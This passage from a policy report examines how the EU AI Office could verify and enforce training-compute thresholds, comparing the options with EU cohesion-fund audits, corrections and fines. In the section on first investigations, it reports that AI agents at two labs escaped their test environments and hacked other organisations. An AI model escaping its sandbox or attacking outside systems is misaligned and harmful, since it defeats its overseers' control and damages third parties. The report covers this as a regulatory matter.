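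The system would use equipment similar to what stock exchanges and telecoms companies already have, and Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months. But nobody has built the whole system and tested it against attacks. Training a model is also harder to monitor than using it to answer questions, because chips exchange enormous amounts of data inside the cluster during training. The auditor would need either a secure boundary around the cluster or devices fast enough to sample the internal traffic.

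Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler approach, which is to limit the network instead of monitoring it. Chips that serve users could work in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry text but not the data that groups would need to exchange to train a model together. With the chips in the accounting example, one group would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. These limits would make the developer's claim about serving users much easier to believe, although the groups could still generate training data.

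### Secure hardware

Chips could also log their own activity in a form that the developer can't change, as Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. As Erben and colleagues describe the proposal, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and somebody would monitor the supply chain so that no chips went missing. Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that the necessary technology was not available yet.

Some of the technology that chips would need to verify how a model was trained already exists. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets an agreed program process secret data without revealing it. With secure versions of both, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. The UK's AI Security Institute has used existing versions in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

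Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to stop an owner from falsifying the records. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these technologies. Some flaws are in the hardware and can't be repaired after manufacture, so the owner would have to replace the chips.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would instead put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But in June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that custom chips good enough for verification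 would take six to ten years, and that open designs such as FlexHEGs would take longer because countries would have to agree on them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could prove that a training run used less than 10^25 FLOP without disclosing the model, the data or the training method.

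Not every "proof of training" would show how much compute was used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a certain output, proofs that each training step followed from the committed data and parameters, and proofs of a more general property of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof that a model with committed parameters achieves a claimed value on a set of test sequences. Such a proof may help check the model's quality, but it doesn't show how many operations went into the model.

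The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters on 2,048 tokens, using one Nvidia A100 chip. The pass itself should take about half a second. Research on proving training is at an earlier stage, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes recent work as beginning to formalise the idea and build prototypes.

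Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only random samples, which would avoid most of the overhead. The developer commits to its training plan, data and starting parameters, and its chips publish hashes of intermediate results during the run. A device on the network independently records hashes of the traffic between machines. When the auditor chooses a step, the developer repeats it and proves that selected results are correct. Each proof also includes a running total of FLOP and fails if the total exceeds the limit the developer declared at the start.

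They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mainly because chips have to work in a fixed order to give identical results each time. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, which would be in 2029, but list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass at a useful scale. Failure there could force them to redesign the whole method.

The proposal also covers only the initial training of models that use all their parameters for every token. It doesn't yet work for mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, both of which are important in current models. Even with a valid proof for one training run, the developer could have done other runs on machines outside the system.

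### Cost and intrusion

A controls audit costs less than most of these methods and needs no new equipment. The table gives rough costs. Hardware costs are based on 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues use.

| Method | Approximate cost | What the developer has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Controls audit | $1 million or more at AAL-2, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate | Auditors read logs and talk to staff |
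| Supplier and cloud records | Probably small, since the companies already keep most of them | Other companies disclose its purchases and rentals |
| Repeating a sample of training | 3% of the run's compute in the example above | Its model and data enter a secure cluster |
| Network monitoring | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the hardware cost, ideally under 1%, or $30 million | Devices, inspections and physical monitoring on site |
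| New chips with better security | Up to $3 billion if all the chips need replacing | Years of waiting, then new hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | An estimated $2–10 million for a $100 million run | Changes to its training software and a device on its network |

A method that is more intrusive for staff may still reveal fewer trade secrets. In a controls audit, people from another company read internal documents and may remember what they saw. A network device that releases only hashes is a nuisance to install but reveals much less. Developers might eventually prefer the device, especially if they face audits several times a year.

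### Combining outside evidence with a controls audit

Supplier records and sensors are best at showing how much computing took place, while the developer's control system is better at showing what it was for, such as whether a large job on rented chips was really a failed experiment.

A good control system also makes compute accounting more accurate. In the fleet example, uncertainty about utilisation left a gap of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the declared training run. If the auditor checks the counters on a random sample of chips and establishes that utilisation was within one percentage point of 40%, the gap shrinks to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Outside sensors on a few of the same chips would show whether the counter readings could be trusted.

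The AI Office could begin with supplier records, cloud records and a quarterly compute account for every developer that has enough chips to cross the threshold. The controls auditor would use the account to decide where to look, starting with any large amount of unexplained chip time. If little is unexplained, the auditor can concentrate on whether the developer classified its jobs correctly.

The Office could reserve on-site meters and network devices for developers that own their data centres and for those that repeatedly fail to account for how their chips' time was used. This would use the most expensive checks where the other evidence is weakest. A regulator should begin with pilots, because a system that has worked only in a simulation will probably produce unexpected errors in a real data centre.

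The Office and the developer should also agree beforehand on what happens when the evidence doesn't match. Cankaya points out that a failed check could come from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the auditor's software. Developers will resist the system if every mismatch leads to an accusation, but it won't deter cheating if they can blame every mismatch on a fault. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then starting a focused investigation, and only then demanding more intrusive checks. A mismatch of 10^23 FLOP at a developer with no model near the threshold may justify no more than a phone call to ask for clarification.

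## Withholding payment, and what could replace it for AI developers

A regulator needs a way to respond when a developer gives a poor explanation for a gap in its records. In shared management, the Commission can stop paying. This puts pressure on the member state, which wants the money and has to show that its spending qualifies. The AI Office doesn't pay developers, so it needs another way to put pressure on those that give poor explanations.

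### Holding back money

Suppose a member state declares €500 million of spending on a programme in a region where the EU pays 60% of costs, so the EU's share is €300 million. The Commission pays 95% of that share, €285 million, during the year and keeps the other €15 million until it accepts the accounts. If the member state then withdraws €10.2 million of the declared spending because of errors, the EU's share falls to about €293.9 million, and the Commission pays a final €8.9 million.

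The 5% that the Commission retains is enough as long as the member state withdraws no more than 5% of what it declared. If the member state withdraws more, it owes the Commission money, which the Commission deducts from later payments to the programme where possible. The Commission retained 10% for 2014–2020, twice the current share.

The Commission can also stop payments during the year. Under Regulation 2021/1060, it may interrupt the deadline for paying a claim for up to six months, or nine if the member state agrees. It can do this without first proving an error, if it has evidence suggesting a serious uncorrected deficiency or information that some of the spending may be irregular. If the member state doesn't fix the problem, the Commission can suspend payments until it does. An interruption should cover only the affected spending where the Commission can identify it, so doubts about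 road contracts needn't hold up money for training courses.

### Corrections with and without a loss

A financial correction excludes irregular spending from EU funding. If a member state discovers that the town never ran a tender for its €200,000 road, it withdraws the claim and can use the EU's €120,000 for another project in the same programme. The country keeps its full allocation, though somebody there still has to pay for the road. The country can lose money if it acts late, because the EU cancels funds that a programme doesn't claim in time.

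A net correction also reduces the country's allocation, so the country loses the €120,000. The Commission imposes one when it and the member state can't agree. For 2014–2020, it also had to impose one if irregular spending revealed a serious deficiency that the national authorities had not already reported and dealt with, whether or not the member state agreed.

When nobody can determine the exact amount of irregular spending, the Commission can apply a flat-rate correction. The European Court of Auditors' special report *Financial corrections in Cohesion policy* (2025) describes an audit in Hungary that found irregularities in 25 of 29 public tenders. The Commission asked for a 10% correction to all the declared spending affected, which came to €157.2 million, and a 10% reduction in future claims for the same contracts. It also agreed that the Hungarian audit authority would not normally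 have to audit those contracts again, which the Court considered contrary to EU law.

An AI developer might offer a similar deal, such as adding 10% to all its compute totals in return for ending the audit. The AI Office should refuse, because the increase would still leave a model reported at 5 × 10^24 FLOP far below the threshold and would not reveal any undeclared training runs.

For 2021–2027, the Commission must make a net correction if it finds that accepted accounts contain irregular spending that the member state had not detected and reported. This gives national authorities a reason to look for their own errors. But the European Court of Auditors points out that a member state can avoid a mandatory net correction by reporting an irregularity without correcting it. A compute regulator should also be lenient with developers that report their own mistakes, but only if they correct their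 reported totals.

### One decision in ten years

The Commission announced in 2013 that net corrections would become its standard response to serious deficiencies in cohesion policy. By the end of April 2025, it had launched 28 correction procedures for the 2014–2020 period and finalised 18. Only one led to a decision by the Commission itself, in September 2025.

The Court examined 16 Commission audits that had proposed corrections. After the final audit report, the Commission and the member state spent an average of 588 days on further exchanges, a stage that the legislation doesn't mention. They agreed during this stage in 14 cases. In the other two, the Commission launched a formal procedure, and the two sides agreed after another 812 and 893 days. None of the 16 cases reduced a programme's allocation.

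Some of the agreed corrections were also much smaller than the Commission's guidelines required. One German authority had awarded a contract without publishing the tender as EU rules required, for which the guidelines set a 100% correction. Germany denied breaking the rules but offered 25% to end the procedure, and the Commission accepted. In Slovakia, a company that had taken part in a cartel won a contract from which the authorities should have excluded it. The Commission first asked for 25% on all the affected contracts but settled for 10% on 48 of them. The Court found neither reduction sufficiently justified.

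Net corrections were rare partly because the legal conditions for them are narrow. Only an economic operator, such as a company or a town, can commit an irregularity, so a managing authority's failure to run its control system properly can't by itself lead to a mandatory net correction, even though such a failure may put the most money at risk.

The Commission also applied the conditions inconsistently. In one French programme, its auditors recalculated the error rate at 44% and still concluded that there was no serious deficiency, mainly because most of the error came from one project. Of the 32 cases the European Court of Auditors reviewed, 16 met the conditions for a mandatory net correction, but the Commission had launched the procedure in two.

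### Whether the threat works

The Commission's checks did recover money for other uses, leading member states to make more than €1 billion in corrections for 2014–2020. The Court's own audits led to another €198 million. The Commission argues that the mere possibility of a net correction deters member states from leaving errors in their accounts.

The argument is plausible, since a threat that always works never has to be carried out. The Court replies that nobody has shown that the threat caused the corrections, and that the threat seems too weak given error rates well above 2%. The settlements support the Court, because a country that agrees to a correction can reuse the money and so has a good reason to agree even if it isn't afraid of a net correction. It may also get a discount if it holds out for two years.

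The corrections were also smaller than the Commission expected. For the programmes and years the Court compared, the two responsible Commission departments had estimated future corrections of about €1.8–2.7 billion. Member states had made about €0.8 billion in corrections by the time of the departments' 2024 reports, though some cases were still open.

Even the records of corrections were unreliable. One department entered a Polish correction of €474,000 as €474 million, which made up more than 60% of the corrections it reported that year. An error of the same factor, 1,000, in a compute register would list a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 2 × 10^22. Someone should therefore audit the AI Office's own register.

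The most useful lesson for the AI Office is to set deadlines before the first dispute. The Court recommends that the Commission set a time limit for every step, start the formal procedure whenever a member state rejects a correction, and reduce the amount only if it documents why. The Office could adopt all three rules without new legislation.

### Paying for results

The Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's main pandemic recovery fund, paid countries for meeting agreed milestones and targets, such as passing a law or renovating a certain number of buildings, instead of reimbursing their costs. If a country missed one, the Commission could suspend part of the payment and give the country six months to meet it.

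Milestones are closer to compute reporting than the road's costs are. An auditor of the road checks whether €200,000 of costs was eligible, and may find that only part of it was. A country has either achieved a stated milestone or not, just as a model's training compute is either above 10^25 FLOP or not.

Confirming a stated fact can leave rule-breaking undetected. The Court of Auditors warned in 2023 that the Commission verified milestones but had little verified information on whether the underlying projects followed EU and national rules, such as those on public tenders. For example, a country could build the 100 schools it promised but break tender rules by giving the contracts to a minister's friends.

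The Commission wants to extend payment for results to much more of the budget. Its proposed European Fund for 2028–2034 would combine cohesion, agriculture and other spending in one plan per country and account for nearly 44% of a €2 trillion budget. In *EU budget 2028-2034* (2026), a press release on two of its opinions, the European Court of Auditors says that milestones need precise definitions so that everyone can tell when a country has met them. The Court also warns that the proposal gives the Commission a smaller role and relies more on national control systems, in which the Court has repeatedly found weaknesses.

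Cohesion policy already does this on a small scale, and its rules would be a good template for a compute report. To get money that isn't linked to costs, a member state must specify in advance the result it will achieve, the unit of measurement, how the result will be verified and what audit trail it will keep. A developer could likewise file, before training, the expected total in FLOP, the counting rules, the logs it will keep and who will check them.

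However, a country that wants its money has to prove that something happened, such as the building of a school, which a photograph and a site visit can confirm. A developer that wants to avoid the threshold has to prove that its model's training compute did not reach 10^25 FLOP. To do that, it has to account for all the compute that went into the model, and no single piece of evidence can show this.

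### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission several powers over developers of general-purpose models, and it has been able to use them since August 2026.

The European Commission can start by requesting a developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance, according to its *Article 91* page. This could include job logs and chip registers. The request must mention the fines for false or incomplete answers, and the developer remains fully responsible for the answers even if its lawyers supply them. The AI Act therefore has no equivalent of the rule that protects managing authorities.

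If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model and can appoint independent experts to do it, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission has to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months before choosing them. It can also make a developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at. Both rules would help keep compute auditors independent and their checks hard to predict.

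But the rules on evaluation are about access to a model. They mention its source code, its parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, but not the records of the cluster that trained it. The Commission might argue that it needs those records too, since access can extend to whatever the developer's employees have, but it would have a stronger case for requesting them as information. Neither the power to evaluate models nor the power to request information expressly allows unannounced visits to a data centre, so an auditor who wanted to check what a randomly chosen chip was doing would probably need the developer's cooperation.

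The closest equivalent to withholding payment is restricting a developer's access to the European market. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. It may also ask the developer to take measures to comply with the documentation duties, which could mean repairing a faulty recording system.

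In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, on the basis of an apparent infringement. It has to point to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A missing FLOP count would probably not be enough by itself, but it might be if the model was powerful and nobody had assessed its risks.

Withdrawing a model is also much less targeted than interrupting a payment. The Commission can hold back the €120,000 for one road while paying for everything else. If it withdraws a model, the hospitals and companies that depend on that model lose it, whether the developer left 1% of the compute out of its report or half. Developers know that a regulator will rightly hesitate to do this over a disputed figure.

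### How large the fines are

For most disputes about compute, the realistic penalty is a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, and for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

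Including negligence matters because a regulator may never be able to show that a developer lied. Suppose a developer's logs for a large job are missing and it can't explain why. The Commission would have trouble proving that someone deleted them, but it might be able to show that a competent company would have kept them.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If it thinks the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected cost is at most €60 million, which might be less than it would gain by releasing a model two months earlier without the required risk assessment. If the chance is 50%, the expected cost is up to €300 million. Better auditing can therefore deter as much as a much larger fine, and it doesn't depend on the Commission's willingness to impose the maximum.

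In practice, the AI Office begins with "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as the Office's "first tool of choice". Formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. This is reasonable for new rules that honest companies may misread. The Commission has also used dialogue in cohesion policy, where it took 588 days on average after the final audit report.

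### The first investigations

The first test of these powers concerns security incidents rather than compute. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers covered topics such as security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

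Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. If it opens the investigations in December, it will have taken about five months from OpenAI's disclosure in July, far less than in any of the cohesion cases in the Court's sample.

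The cases could still matter a great deal for compute. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says they raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. If the Commission establishes that it can investigate internal research, it will have a better argument for asking about large training runs that a developer keeps in-house. If a court rejects that view, a developer could refuse to answer questions about such runs.

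### Penalties in the United States

American law offers a compute regulator weaker penalties. California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

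SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report a compute figure. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that privately undercounts its compute and concludes that the law doesn't apply may not have made any statement. The state would first have to prove that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Lying to a federal agency is a crime that can bring up to five years in prison. This would be a strong deterrent if developers had to send an agency their compute figures, but there has been no general federal duty to report them since President Trump revoked the executive order. A compute control system needs a declaration by a named executive, so personal liability would suit it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already makes it a crime for executives of listed companies to knowingly certify false financial reports.

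The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come closer to the EU's way of withholding payment. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over information on request. They could not deploy a system until they complied, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would therefore have a reason to supply evidence quickly, as a member state does when it wants the Commission to resume payments. But the bill has the same weakness at the threshold, because a developer that reports 9 × 10^25 operations appears to fall outside the bill.

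### Counting unexplained compute towards the threshold

When a town can't produce an invoice, the Commission withholds payment without having to prove that the town never did the work. A compute regulator could get a similar effect by counting any compute as training compute unless the developer can show that it used that compute for something else.

Suppose a developer reports a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and its quarterly compute account leaves 3 × 10^24 unexplained. Under the rule, the AI Office would presume that the model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and was above the EU's threshold. The developer would have, say, two months to respond. If it found records showing that half of the unexplained compute was used to answer customers' questions, the presumed total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24, and the presumption would lapse. If a developer had more than 10^25 FLOP unexplained, the Office would presume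 that it had trained an undeclared model.

The main argument for the rule is that the developer has the evidence and the regulator doesn't. Without the rule, a developer with something to hide is better off keeping poor logs than good ones. The EU's funding rules share the burden of proof in a similar way. Before the Commission makes a correction, the member state has two months to comment and to show that the irregularity is smaller than the Commission thinks.

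The rule could easily be unfair, though. Suppose 20 developers each submit four accounts a year, and 10% of honest accounts have a gap above the limit because of lost logs or faulty counters. That makes about eight false presumptions a year. If one developer hides a training run and the rule catches it 80% of the time, only about one presumption in eleven is correct, so fining everyone the rule caught would mostly punish honest companies.

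It would also be harder on large companies, since 2% of a very large fleet's time is enough for a training run above the threshold. If a developer had three models at 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, the full missing 3 × 10^24 FLOP could have gone into any one of them, but not into all three. The Office could count it only once, and would have no good way to choose which model to add it to.

Cloud companies need separate treatment because they often don't know what their customers' computing jobs were for. A cloud company should have to show who rented its chips, and the customer should have to explain how it used them. The rule also shouldn't cover periods before developers knew which logs they had to keep.

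The AI Act doesn't contain such a rule. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page sets out a similar-looking presumption in the Act, that a model above the compute threshold has systemic risk, but there the compute is already known. The proposed rule would mean inferring the compute itself from unexplained chip time, and that inference is much weaker.

An inference that was right only one time in eleven would be hard to defend in court as grounds for a fine, especially as the Commission has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. In competition cases, the Court of Justice lets the Commission presume that a parent company controls the conduct of a subsidiary it wholly owns, unless the parent proves otherwise, but that presumption is nearly always true.

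The Commission can get part of the effect in two ways under existing law. It can request a compute account as information and fine a developer for an incomplete answer, provided it can explain why it needs the account to assess compliance. Article 52 also lets it designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, using criteria that include benchmark results and numbers of users as well as compute. If it suspects that a powerful model was trained with more than the reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it may be able to designate the model without establishing the true figure. However, it can only designate models it knows about, and a developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

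The best version of the rule would therefore lead to an inspection instead of a fine. A developer that left too much compute unexplained would have to open its raw logs to an auditor chosen by the AI Office. If the gap came back the next quarter, the developer would have to accept and pay for meters or network devices. An honest developer with a faulty counter would lose a few weeks of staff time, while a dishonest one would have to let in the people most likely to find the hidden run. EU lawmakers would probably have to write the rule into the Act, since its current enforcement powers don't clearly let the Commission impose it.

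### Two years against 110 days

Even a well-designed penalty may come too late. The table compares how long several procedures take with the interval between major model releases, which Gomez and colleagues put at roughly 110 days.

| Procedure | Length | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's minimum time to answer the Commission's preliminary findings under the AI Act | 21 days | Fewer than 1 |
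| From OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 to the earliest expected formal investigation | About 5 months | 1 |
| From the town's payment to its contractor to acceptance of the accounts | About 21 months | 5 or 6 |
| Average follow-up after a Commission audit in cohesion policy | 588 days | 5 |
| Longer of the two formal correction cases, including follow-up | 1,331 days | 12 |
| Time limit for fines under the AI Act | 5 years | 16 |

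The EU can still recover its money after a long delay, but an order to withdraw a model may affect hardly anyone if it comes after 21 months and the developer has already replaced the model.

Fines don't lose their force in this way. The five-year period restarts each time the Commission requests information or takes another step in an investigation, up to a limit of ten years. Developers should therefore have to keep their logs while an investigation is open, even if the normal retention period has ended.

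An old figure can also affect the figures for new models. Suppose a developer reports a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, then trains it with another 5 × 10^23 and releases the result as a new model. The developer will report 9.5 × 10^24 for the new model, when the true figure is 1.15 × 10^25. If an auditor corrects the first total two years late, the total for every later model built on the same parameters needs correcting too.

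The AI Office could also borrow the EU's practice of deducting what a programme owes from its next payment. If a developer's records for one model are unreliable, the Office could insist on testing the developer's recording system before its next large training run starts. The developer would then risk a delay to its next model, which would probably worry it more than the withdrawal of a model it has already replaced.
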